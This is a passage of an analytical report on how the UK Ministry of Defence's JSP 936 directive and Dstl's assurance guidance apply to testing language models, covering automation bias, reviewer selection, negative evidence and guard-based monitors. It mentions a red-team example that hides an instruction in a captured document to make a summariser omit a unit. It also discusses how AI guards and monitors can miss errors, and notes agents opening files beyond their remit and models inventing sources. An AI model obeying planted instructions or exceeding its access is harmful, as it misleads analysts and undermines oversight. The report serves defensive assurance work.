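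| 180 | Have a relevant expert make additional checks on output that supports important or risky decisions | Should |

The compulsory rules on people mostly concern planning who does what and who is accountable for it. The measures most likely to help a person notice a wrong output, such as an independent source or an expert check, are recommendations. Paragraph 185 does require "appropriate training and supervision" until staff are competent, but it does not mention trust.

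Paragraph 58 is unusually hard to apply to language models because a new use may require only a new prompt. With most software, a new use requires new development, which gives somebody an occasion to re-examine who is in control. But an analyst who has been using a language model to summarise reports can simply ask it to recommend which report to act on, which changes the context of use without any decision by the project team.

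Under paragraph 125, the analysis must make sure that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. It must also establish what part people play in safety, performance and "preventing AI bias", and how the design supports them. In paragraph 42, the Ministry wants teams to identify sources of information other than the AI, so that they can understand how much the AI may influence an operator's decisions. The operator may also use those sources to check the AI, but only if there is time.

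### Whether people catch plausible errors

Human oversight works only if people notice when the AI is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, is a well-known obstacle, and recent experiments suggest it is a serious one when people use language models.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. The applicants were all equally qualified men, and participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a severely biased AI, participants chose the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time, as HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported. These results fit the warning in paragraph 66 better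 than the hope in paragraph 125 that people will prevent AI bias.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on false statements. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser, and then answered those five again. Some had an AI adviser that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-wrong adviser 21 per cent of the time and the always-right one 67 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent, so being consistently right gave an adviser no advantage.

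Even feedback helped less when people were unsure. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last question was one that the participant had felt least confident about. After four wrong answers, each followed by a correction, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61 per cent of its participants, compared with about 40 per cent who would have switched by chance. Participants had been warned that the adviser might not always be correct and told to think critically.

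These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues told the model to persuade people and allowed it to make things up, but a summarising tool is given no such instructions. The questions were also hard, since participants in the first experiment initially got only 49 per cent right. But the result on feedback applies directly to defence. A planner who accepts a false estimate of enemy strength may not discover the error for weeks, if ever, and so has little chance to learn when to distrust the tool.

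People also judge answers partly by how they look. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A language model can write a long, formal answer with many citations whether or not the content is true.

Paragraph 180 recommends experts for the most important checks, and expertise helps. In the students' experiment, those who were more confident at first were harder to persuade. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. The researchers made up the suggestions and kept the first ten correct to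 build trust, so the study measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real tool performs. An expert who sees the AI's answer first may therefore not provide the independent check that the Ministry wants.

### Better training and better interfaces

The Ministry does not, however, expect untrained people to do this work. The best military evidence for training comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer.

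Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials where an AI's advice contradicted their first answer, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages are of all such trials, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which suggests that telling users how well a system has been tested can help them decide how far to trust it.

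Training may not be the cause, however, since nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public. And the task allowed a quick visual check against a guide, which a planner cannot do with an invented engineering survey. Training may also do little to stop people rejecting correct advice, which happened in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. A course that only taught people to be suspicious would lose much of the benefit of a good model.

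A trial with physicians had less encouraging results. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The course may have helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison.

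Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective interfaces prompt users to think critically and verify the output independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that adding explanations to an output does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A summarising tool that shows the original passage beside each claim would therefore probably do more good than one that explains its reasoning at length.

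A team could also supply the missing feedback through training. Paragraph 129 describes it as essential that training covers a wide variety of scenarios, including ones that force people to fall back on other ways of working. Instructors know the right answers in an exercise, so they can plant false outputs and tell trainees straight afterwards which ones they missed.

### Which outputs reach a reviewer

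Even a good reviewer can correct only the outputs they see, so if a tool produces thousands a day, the team has to choose which ones a person will check. A common suggestion is to pick those with low confidence scores. *Beyond accuracy* tried this with its classification of parliamentary questions, using a hypothetical rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a person.

With the standard prompt, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of outputs. It seemed to work, since the outputs it did not flag were 83.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.6 per cent for the whole set. With a prompt to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of the same model's outputs, and the rest were hardly more accurate than the whole set. Across eight versions of the set-up, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. Part of the explanation may be that the procedure sometimes read the score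 before the model had reached its final answer. But a team that changed its prompt and kept its threshold could lose nearly all of its human checking without noticing.

Agreement between versions is not a reliable sign that a label is correct either. All eight versions had similar accuracy, between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent, but they disagreed on the labels for 24.3 per cent of questions. For another 191 questions, all eight gave the same label but the human coders had chosen a different one, so a reviewer who checked only the questions on which the versions disagreed would miss these cases.

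*Beyond accuracy* covers 37 documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, none of them from the Ministry of Defence. The UK and EU documents both call for organisations to test AI before use, monitor it, retest it after changes and have people review outputs when the stakes are high. Some go further than JSP 936 on reviewers. A UK testing framework for the public sector recommends testing whether non-technical users can identify hallucinations and bias. Its example pass mark requires reviewers to find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias directly and requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them training, authority and support.

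JSP 936 does not explicitly require measuring how many errors the human checkers catch. Paragraph 122 does require involving users in testing the system, which would be a good time to measure this. For example, a team could add 50 false statements to a batch of summaries, give the batch to the analysts who will do the checking, and count how many they find.

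## What Dstl's assurance guidance adds

Dstl, the Ministry's research laboratory, published advice on how to gather evidence about AI systems roughly three years before the public version of JSP 936. The guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, was last updated in December 2021 and is one of Dstl's "biscuit books", a series for non-specialists. It predates ChatGPT by a year and does not discuss language models. Most of its examples are vehicles, cameras and robots, so a team that wants to use it for a language model has to adapt its advice.

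### The link with the directive

The guide is not among the directive's thirteen references. Paragraph 25 may require teams to review it, since it is government guidance, but nothing in JSP 936 requires them to follow it.

The documented connection between the directive and Dstl's guide is a survey of assurance methods that both cite, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019). Under paragraph 157 of the directive, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In footnote 17, the Ministry of Defence credits these four properties to the survey's 2021 journal version. The survey gives Ashmore's affiliation as Dstl, with a note that he did the research as a visiting fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, to which his co-authors at the University of York also belonged. The directive's data criteria therefore come partly from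 a Dstl scientist, but not from Dstl's official advice.

The guide and the directive also resemble each other in places. Both describe how engineers lose the ability to trace a requirement to its implementation when a system learns from data. Both warn against tuning a model to its test data, starting with the words "It can be tempting". Shared authors or borrowing would explain these similarities, but they do not show that the Ministry adopted the rest of the guide. The guide's most useful idea for language models, the search for negative evidence, does not appear in JSP 936 by name.

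### Process evidence and product evidence

According to Dstl, an assurance case generally contains two kinds of evidence. Process-based evidence concerns how the developers built the system, including whether they followed the engineering practices they claim to follow. Product-based evidence comes from testing and using the finished system. The buyer of a language model will have little process-based evidence unless the supplier cooperates. A supplier's track record and professional accreditation can fill part of the gap, but Dstl expects them to provide only limited assurance.

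The guide's advice on computer hardware fits this situation better than its advice on AI. Buyers of mass-market chips often cannot get the designs, so they must rely more on "black-box" testing, which means feeding in inputs and examining the outputs. Dstl warns that such tests mostly give confidence in one combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that every change means testing again. For a language model, the changes would include a new version from the supplier, a reworded standing instruction or a new folder of reference documents.

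Dstl's advice on training data doesn't apply well to large language models. Dstl treats training data as a partial statement of requirements, which makes sense when a team collects pictures of cats because it wants a system that recognises cats. But nobody at the Ministry chose the training text of a commercial language model, and the team's own requirements are mostly in the prompt.

### Negative evidence

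Dstl also advises teams to look for negative evidence by trying to make the system "falter and misbehave". If they find none, Dstl says, "we probably haven't looked hard enough".

The summariser's score of 97 per cent on 500 well-referenced reports provides plenty of positive evidence. To look for negative evidence, the team might give it a report with two pages missing and see whether it fills the gap with something plausible. They might also give it a report that contradicts itself about the date of a convoy and see whether it picks a date without mentioning the contradiction. This is close to propensity testing, because the team starts from what the model might do wrong. Dstl recommends looking for negative evidence on general engineering grounds, as part of any balanced assurance case.

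The advice needs some adjustment for language models, though. An hour of awkward questions will usually produce several failures, so finding some negative evidence is little proof of a thorough search. The team also needs to know how often the situation that causes a failure arises in real use, and how much harm would follow. A summariser that invents sources whenever a page is missing is a serious problem in a headquarters that scans its paperwork in a hurry, but one that does so only when a report is in verse matters little. Dstl has no rule for weighing such findings against good average performance, and admits that it is still unclear how much assurance is enough.

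Dstl's advice on counting errors helps a little. Mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign is worse than most other confusions, so Dstl wants teams to understand each type of error separately. In a summary, a test that only counted omitted words would score dropping "heavy" from "heavy rain" the same as dropping "not" from "not mined".

### "The system should never"

Dstl says that requirements beginning "the system should always" or "the system should never" are particularly valuable for assurance. It suggests that it might be easier to describe what should not happen than everything that may. This approach suits language models, since nobody can list every acceptable summary of a report.

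The value of such a rule depends on how well it can be checked. "The system should never send a message outside the headquarters" is easy to enforce, because an administrator can block the route whatever the model writes. "The system should never cite a document that is not in the library" is also manageable, because ordinary software can look up each citation and withhold the output if a document is missing. Both would count as functional constraints under paragraph 75 of the directive. "The system should never give a misleading summary" is just as easy to write down, but checking it requires someone who has read the original. Tests can find breaches of that rule, but they only sample the model's behaviour, so they cannot show that the system will never break it.

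Dstl also recommends making red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system, an integral part of security testing. The directive requires teams to analyse threats and vulnerabilities but does not mention red teams. The attackers Dstl considers are hostile states, criminals and inquisitive hobbyists. For a language model, a red team might hide an instruction in a captured document to leave one unit out of every summary. But language models also go wrong for users who mean no harm, such as an analyst who asks for a source and receives an invented one. A red team that only imitates attackers might never test for this, so its brief should also include acting as hurried and careless users.

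### The four input domains

To help teams judge whether they have run enough tests, Dstl sorts inputs into four overlapping domains.

| Domain | Dstl's description | Example for a tool that summarises logistics reports |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Anything the software can accept, much of it nonsensical | Any text short enough for the model to read |
| Operational | Inputs that the algorithm would expect in use | Logistics reports and the staff's requests |
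| Failure | Inputs that may arrive when a related system fails | A report that the scanner cut off halfway |
| Adversarial | Inputs that may arrive during a deliberate attack | A report containing a hidden instruction to the model |

The failure domain applies well to language models. A team can list the ways its scanner, search tool or database might fail and produce test documents for each failure.

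The input domain causes more trouble, but not because of its size, since an image classifier also has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts grey-scale images of 256 by 256 pixels. With 256 possible shades for each pixel, there are 256 to the power of 65,536 such images, a number with about 158,000 digits. But nearly all of them are meaningless static. The images that matter vary with a fairly small number of physical conditions, such as light, weather and distance, and a team can vary these one at a time and see what it has covered.

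Almost anything a person might type into a language model means something, and the model will usually respond to it. A logistics summariser given a tax question or a request to plan an ambush may well answer fluently, with no sign that the input was outside its job.

The difference between two texts is also hard to measure. Dstl notes that a larger number of evenly spaced inputs covers a domain better, which is easy to picture for temperatures or camera angles. But "The bridge is mined" and "The bridge is not mined" differ by one word and have opposite meanings, while "Someone has laid explosives under the crossing" shares almost no words with the first and means much the same. Dstl distinguishes mathematical, or "syntactic", coverage from "semantic" coverage, which is meaningful in context, and observes that most coverage arguments use the mathematical kind. For text, a team would have to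 rely mainly on the semantic kind. It might list how reports vary, such as in length, originating unit and quality of English, and test a range of each. But the team would be relying on its own judgement to draw up the list, and the next report might differ in a way nobody had thought of.

This was difficult even before chatbots. Ashmore and colleagues classed measuring the coverage of both the operational and the adversarial domains as open challenges.

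The guide includes failures and attacks in the operational domain, whereas the survey by Ashmore and colleagues defines them only as parts of the input domain. The survey also separates failures from normal operation, so a fly on the camera lens is an operational matter but a cracked lens is a failure. The choice of definition affects which of the directive's rules applies. Paragraph 170 requires teams to test whether the AI meets its requirements across its operational design domain (ODD), whereas paragraph 171 requires them to demonstrate "safe behaviours" for inputs outside it. If a report with a hidden instruction is inside the ODD, the tool has to summarise it acceptably, but if it is outside, refusing and alerting the analyst would probably be enough. Paragraph 209 treats adversarial action as a possible cause of "excursions" from the ODD, which fits the survey better than the guide.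 Still, a headquarters that expects such documents every week would be wise to apply the stricter test in paragraph 170.

### An operational design domain for free text

Several of the directive's duties depend on knowing whether an input is inside the ODD. Under paragraph 170, tests must include boundary conditions and realistic edge cases. Under paragraph 173, teams should provide evidence that they have tested enough, such as a measure of how much of the ODD the tests covered. Under paragraph 179, they must monitor the operational environment to make sure the system stays within the ODD. For a drone cleared to fly in daylight and in winds below 25 knots, a light sensor and a wind gauge would do much of this monitoring.

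A team can define a language model's ODD by who may use the tool, which documents it may read and for what tasks, since describing all the permitted text is hardly practical. "English-language logistics reports of up to 20 pages, summarised for headquarters staff" is a usable definition, and ordinary software can check each document's language and length. The user's request is harder to check. "Summarise this report" and "Summarise this report and tell me which convoy to cancel" may come from the same person and concern the same document, but only the first is within the tested task.

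One solution is to replace the request box with a button that always sends the same tested instruction. The task would then stay the same, though the reports would still vary. Staff could no longer ask follow-up questions, which may be the main reason they wanted a language model. A team might reasonably keep the request box for low-risk work, but should probably move towards the button for riskier uses.

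When the Ministry buys a civil robotic or autonomous system, paragraph 36 requires the team to identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for. The maker of a general-purpose language model may never have specified the conditions it was designed for, in which case the team has no baseline for the comparison.

### Adelard's argument templates

Dstl also commissioned more detailed work from the safety consultancy Adelard. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates that teams can adapt to argue that an autonomous system containing machine learning is safe. The main example is a sensor in a self-driving vehicle.

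The templates give negative evidence a formal place in the assurance case. The writer records each claim alongside its "defeaters", or reasons it might not be supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. The team then has to gather more evidence, simplify the system, narrow the claim or change the argument. This method works for language models without alteration. Suppose a team claims that its summariser reports every fuel shortage. Finding a report whose shortage the tool missed would rebut the claim. Learning that the test reports were on the internet before the supplier trained the model would undercut it, because the training data may have included them.

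The practice of making narrow claims also applies to language models. For sensors, Bloomfield and colleagues consider it plausible to claim that a system correctly identifies 95 per cent of the traffic lights in Vitoria, with 60 per cent confidence. A similar claim about a language model would name the task and the type of document instead of calling the model accurate.

Bloomfield and colleagues' safety monitor is harder to transfer. It limits how much trust the AI needs by surrounding it with simpler, more trustworthy parts. "Guards" watch the AI, and a recovery function takes over when they detect a problem. An environment guard looks for unsuitable inputs, such as those caused by bad weather. A health guard looks for signs that the model is under strain, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs or outputs break set limits. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep AI out of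 the guards because the guards need more assurance than the AI sensor, and using AI in them might make their behaviour impossible to verify.

A monitor is feasible only if someone can describe a region of operation that is safe and useful, in terms that are easier to assure than the AI itself. The system must also be able to detect when it leaves that region and respond. Language models that operate software can often meet these conditions, because a guard can compare each command with a list of permitted actions, files and recipients, and block the rest. However, the guard would not detect a false statement in a message to a permitted recipient.

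A guard without AI can check little more than the surface of prose, such as whether the cited documents exist and whether every figure in a summary also appears in the original. These checks are useful if, for example, the report gives a bridge's limit as 14 tonnes and the summary gives 40, because the guard can then withhold the summary. But if the 40 comes from a paragraph about a different bridge, the summary passes. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar weakness in sensors, where a minor change in the input can change the output significantly while leaving it within the permitted range. They also accept that behaviour guards are not feasible for every behaviour, particularly complex ones whose limits are hard to define.

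A second language model could act as the guard and judge meaning, but this brings back the difficulty that the design was meant to avoid, and the second model may fail on the same passages as the first. Where nobody can fully verify an AI guard, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest arguing from its reliability instead of its correctness. A Ministry team could test the second model with planted false statements, just as it could test human checkers. A guard that caught 80 per cent of them would spare analysts many errors, but they could not treat the lack of a warning as proof that a summary was sound.

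Using more models would not necessarily help. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of real objects, and 90 per cent of their detections are genuine, a majority vote raises both figures to 99.1 per cent. This result depends on the sensors being independent, whereas language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If all five models have learned the same error, the majority answer will be wrong. It is also harder to take a majority vote on five written summaries than on five sensor reports of "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

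One technique for health guards partly transfers to large language models. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, concentrating the changes on the features that most affect the output, and counts how many copies produce the same result. If 19 out of 20 do, the confidence score is 0.95. A team could try something similar by rewording a question 20 times, if the answers are short enough to compare. But the score measures stability, so a model that gave the same false answer to all 20 versions would score 1.0.

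When a guard detects a problem, a text tool can usually reach a safe state more easily than a vehicle can. A car has to find somewhere safe to stop, and Dstl points out that the middle lane of a motorway is not safe. A summariser can show the analyst the original report. This works if the analyst has time to read it and the guard does not intervene too often, since Dstl observes that a system that is nearly always in its safe state is not much use.

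### What Dstl has published since

Under an agreement signed in June 2023, Dstl and Google Cloud ran a language model hackathon for the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), where more than 200 people explored the opportunities and risks for defence. Dstl's guide *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (July 2023) does not name language models or generative AI, but it is relevant to testing them.

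Its authors had tried to measure by experiment whether AI helped intelligence analysts, but the experiments were less useful than they had hoped. Few military staff were free to take part, and nobody could know what would have happened if an analyst had decided differently. They also distinguish puzzles, which have checkable answers, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. A team can score a language model's answers to puzzles, but it won't have the answers to mysteries when it needs them. It can still test whether the model invents evidence or conceals its uncertainty when responding to mysteries.

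For these reasons, Dstl recommends trying AI with real users in realistic conditions, alongside more scientific methods. It worries that analysts will distrust a system that does not show how it reached its answer, and jokes about untrusted systems worth millions of pounds gathering dust in cupboards. The experiments with always-wrong advisers suggest that people may instead trust a language model too much.

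In 2025, Dstl added sections to its introductory guide, *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning*, including one on why these technologies are "not perfect". Dstl's descriptions of the guide's chapters do not mention language models or generative AI.

Dstl's most detailed public account of testing language models is a July 2025 case study, *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*. Over six months, Dstl and the engineering company Frazer-Nash examined whether a language model could reliably answer questions about the output of Command: Modern Operations, a simulation that produces large volumes of complex data. They combined a locally run model with retrieval, which finds relevant records and adds them to the prompt. They also built a tool to measure how accurate and reliable the answers were. Frazer-Nash (2025) saw "great potential" to reduce the burden on operators.

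This is performance testing, and the setting suits it unusually well. The simulation's records show what happened, so a checker can compare them with the model's account, and a model run on the team's own computers need not change until the team changes it. Dstl concludes that language models can help "if used in the right way", but its case study includes no accuracy figures and no description of what the model did when the records did not contain an answer.

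The AI ethics cards are less technical. Dstl invited bids for a training tool in spring 2024, and a King's College London team led by David Whetham won the contract, according to the September minutes of the MOD's ethics panel (MOD, 2024). None of the 29 cards filed under *Understanding* mentions language models in its title, but one is relevant to the choice between the performance and propensity readings.

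That card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems*, summarises a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons by Heather Roff and David Danks. They distinguish trust based on a system's predictable behaviour from trust based on understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions. They argue that the first may be adequate for simple tools but not for systems that adapt to the unpredictable conditions of war. The card describes JSP 936 as containing guidance "informed by such concerns". This gives the propensity reading limited support. A disposition is much like what a propensity test measures, but the card credits the directive with training, transparent design and continuing evaluation, all of which a team could do without testing propensities. A disclaimer also says the cards are meant to start discussion, not to replace the processes in the directive.

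The unpublished Part 2 of JSP 936 might settle more. *The UK's AI Principles*, a Dstl card, mentions one-page sheets in Part 2's Appendix C setting out the main requirements of each ethical principle, although it gives the publication's number as JSP 536, apparently by mistake. The sheet on understanding would presumably show what the Ministry expects teams to ask.

As of 5 December 2026, a search finds no public Dstl guide to assuring language models. Dstl publishes most of its open research in peer-reviewed outlets (Dstl, 2025), so narrower studies may exist, and it may also advise the Ministry privately. DAIC's handbook offers practitioners some help, but Dstl's main public advice on assuring AI is still its 2021 guide. In that guide, Dstl advises that a team that cannot make a convincing assurance case may have to build the safety controls from non-AI technology.

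## The case that measured performance satisfies the directive

The principle of understanding (paragraph 49c) does not specify what people must understand about an AI system. On the performance reading, a team satisfies the principle if it knows how well a language model does its task and how much risk remains. The best support for this reading is in the Ministry's explanation of the principle.

### What paragraph 60 offers in place of explanation

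Paragraph 59 counts against the performance reading, because there the Ministry of Defence attributes understanding to "a combination of transparency and explainability", and a test score is neither. But in paragraph 60 the Ministry concedes that explanations are often unavailable, since even designers and operators who know in depth how a machine learning system works may find it difficult or impossible to explain one of its decisions in terms a person can follow. It continues, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." For that reason, it calls testing, evaluation, verification and validation "critically important".

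The end of paragraph 60 supports this case most strongly because it uses the principle's own verb, "understand". Staff may be unable to explain any individual operation, but they can "understand the overall level of risk associated with a system and its performance". They can then judge whether the system is effective and safe, and whether its benefits justify its risks. This is the closest the Ministry comes to saying what it means to understand an AI system. The paragraph contains neither "must" nor "should", so it creates no exemption from the principle, but it is good evidence of what the Ministry meant by "appropriately".

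Paragraph 49 recommends reading the principles in the context of their source, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Two passages in that paper favour the performance reading. Because some machine learning systems are "black boxes", the Ministry requires an audit of "either the systems or their outputs" that is thorough enough for the people formally accountable. The word "either" implies that checking outputs can be enough. The Ministry also wants staff to have "a suitable level of understanding of the performance and parameters" of their systems under the principle of reliability, and traces this idea to the principle of understanding.

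A third passage fits the performance reading less well. Depending on the role and the system, the right level of understanding "may also demand an understanding of system performance and potential fail states". A fail state is a way the system can go wrong, and a score of 97 per cent does not show what happens in the other 3 per cent. A defender of the performance reading could answer that a breakdown of the errors by type would show much of this. That seems fair, but then a single accuracy figure will often be too little even on that reading.

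### Enough understanding for each group

Paragraph 61 calls only for a level of understanding "sufficient" for responsible development and use. Teams must identify the groups of people who interact with the AI or its development, and analyse what each group needs to know. Under paragraph 62, explanations should suit those needs. Paragraph 63 recommends mechanisms for providing the right level of understanding throughout the system's life, including ways to make people aware that a system contains AI.

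A clerk who loads logistics reports into a tool that summarises them may need to know only which documents it can handle. The analyst who reads the summaries needs to know how often the tool leaves out facts, and which kinds. The risk owner needs to know the error rate, the uncertainty around it and the likely harm. Performance tests and a clear description of the task can provide nearly all of this information, and none of these people needs to know why the model chose a particular word.

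Paragraph 64 adds that where security or intellectual property prevents full visibility, teams should find other ways to gain sufficient understanding. For a commercial language model, measuring the outputs is the obvious alternative.

The word "sufficient" can also count against the performance reading. An officer deciding whether a model may operate software across a headquarters network would reasonably want to know what the model does when it meets a restriction. If the analysis under paragraph 61 shows that the officer needs this information, an accuracy figure is not sufficient. The text therefore better supports the claim that measured performance can be enough, as it probably is for many routine uses, than the claim that it always is.

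### Targets, equivalence and tolerable errors

Paragraph 76 requires performance targets, which let a colleague check part of what "understanding" means. Suppose the summariser is tested on 500 reports, each marked pass or fail, and 97 per cent pass. Allowing for chance, its true pass rate is probably between 95 and 98 per cent, so the team can be fairly confident that it meets a target of 95 per cent.

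Showing that an error is rare takes much more evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model invents a source in fewer than one summary in 1,000, a team would need to check about 3,000 summaries and find no invented sources. Both calculations assume that the test reports resemble the ones the tool will receive in use.

Where AI supplements or replaces an existing approach, the team must also consider whether the existing targets remain acceptable. If they do, under paragraph 77 it may be appropriate to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE) to them. The Ministry does not define the phrase further, but "globally" suggests an overall comparison, in which better results in one area can offset worse results in another. If the accepted standard is 30 serious mistakes per 1,000 summaries, a model that makes 20 would presumably pass, even if a few of the 20 are mistakes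 that no officer would make.

Under paragraph 207, some systems may tolerate "a level of incorrect specific outputs" if the overall outcome is acceptable. The Ministry suggests that this may be a key difference between assuring AI and traditional software, and that without such tolerance the gains from AI "may be lost unnecessarily". For example, a tool that flags supply reports for a clerk's attention might wrongly flag one in 20. If the clerk discards the wrongly flagged reports in seconds and no real shortage goes unnoticed, the system as a whole works. The Ministry's examples of an acceptable outcome include "ethical" as well as "safe", so a personnel tool whose errors all fell on one group would not be acceptable just because its average performance was good.

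Paragraph 208 extends the comparison to people. Where AI replaces a human decision or an older technology, a team may be able to argue that the specific risk is no greater than before. The Ministry's example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when humans planned the routes. This is a persuasive argument for the performance reading, because nobody can explain exactly how a human planner's brain chooses a route either. But the Ministry does not judge people on results alone, since it vets them for sensitive posts by asking about their honesty and loyalties as well as their competence.

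### What engineers mean by "behaviour"

In safety engineering, "behaviour" commonly means what a system does under given conditions, judged against its requirements. An engineer who reports that a valve is misbehaving means that it opens at the wrong pressure. In everyday speech the word suggests character or habits, so anyone who thinks the directive demands more than measured performance is likely to cite its references to AI "behaviour", including those in paragraphs 65 and 70. Those references can also be read in the engineering sense.

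The Ministry of Defence often uses the word "behaviour" in this way. In paragraph 73, AI is reliable when its behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria. Under paragraph 138, detailed software requirements set out how the software will achieve "the behaviour required by the system". In paragraph 37, credible but incorrect outputs are an example of "incorrect behaviours".

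The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026, gives some further support because it links test evidence directly to understanding. It defines test and evaluation as collecting and analysing evidence about "the behaviour and performance of systems", which people use to understand and improve the systems and to assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. But the use of both "behaviour" and "performance" suggests that they don't mean exactly the same thing, and the guidance also warns that higher levels of autonomy and AI "challenge established approaches" to testing.

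The engineering usage is harder to apply to a language model that operates software. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that hold less well for agentic systems. They argue that the unit of behaviour for an AI agent is a whole course of action, including the tools and memory it uses and the tasks it delegates. A model could open files it should not have read and still produce the right stock figure, and a test that checked only the figure would record a success.

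A defender could reply that engineers can write requirements for the whole course of action, such as "retrieves the figure using only the stores database". Richard and colleagues consider narrow claims like this supportable if the methods for testing them mature. The argument from usage therefore shows that the word "behaviour" does not by itself create a duty to test a model's propensities, but it leaves open whether those propensities fall outside the behaviour that teams must specify and test.

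### Numbers that fit in a contract

Performance requirements also let both sides of a contract tell whether the supplier has met them. According to *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, an assurance requirement states the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. For the summariser, the claim might be that version 4.1 rarely omits a critical fact. The tool would summarise 1,000 of last year's reports, chosen at random, at a rate of 200 an hour, and two logisticians would check the summaries. It would pass if no more than 3 per cent of the summaries omitted a critical fact and the upper end of the uncertainty range was below 5 per cent.

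A supplier can price that requirement and a buyer can enforce it, whereas "The model must not tend to mislead" would produce years of argument. But the first requirement has this advantage because it is measurable, and a team could write an equally exact requirement about invented sources or ignored restrictions. The practical argument therefore supports avoiding vague requirements more than it supports leaving propensities out.

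CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Ministry opened a three-month route for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. A team with three months will probably prefer tests it can specify at the start.

The Ministry's own practice also supports this reading. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025) describes a platform for comparing up to 100 suppliers' models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, but not propensity. The tests are based on requirements such as JSP 936. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* describes a competition in which suppliers of computer vision had to show strong performance at detecting military objects.

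This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Defence AI Centre presents the arena as a way of selecting promising models before more comprehensive testing, so its four categories need not cover everything the directive requires. Tests of robustness might also reveal some tendencies. An object detector makes fewer choices than a language model, so its buyer has less reason to ask about its tendencies.

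The Ministry has not yet fully put the contractual part into practice either. CSIS finds that the directive's duties to monitor AI and to keep assuring it after modification do not yet translate into concrete contract terms. It recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish minimum assurance thresholds for each risk level. Until such thresholds exist, two teams could buy the same model for the same purpose and hold it to different standards.

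A contract must also specify which test questions count towards the score. *Beyond accuracy* found that excluding questions whose correct label was disputed raised the reported accuracy without any change to the model. A model's score is only part of the evidence the Ministry wants. According to Whittaker, the Defence AI Centre's handbook says developers should consider usability and effects on people as well as technical performance, and suppliers should provide evidence about the whole system. The performance reading is consistent with this if "performance" includes how well people do their work with the tool.

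### What paragraph 60 leaves unanswered

The main weakness of the performance reading is that paragraph 60 concerns explanation. The Ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a model produced a particular sentence, and relies on testing instead, without specifying which behaviours to test. Propensity tests, such as measuring how often a model invents sources, fit this approach because they do not require explanations of individual decisions, and their results help people judge the overall level of risk. Paragraph 60 is therefore an argument against demanding a full account of a model's inner workings, but not against propensity testing.

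The phrase "overall level of risk" may even require such knowledge. Suppose a headquarters processes 1,000 reports a month, 50 of which make claims without giving a source, and the model invents a source for 40 per cent of those 50. The headquarters will receive 20 summaries with invented sources every month. A team that had tested the model only on well-referenced reports would not learn of this risk from the model's score. As *AI-GRACE* warns, a total accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors.

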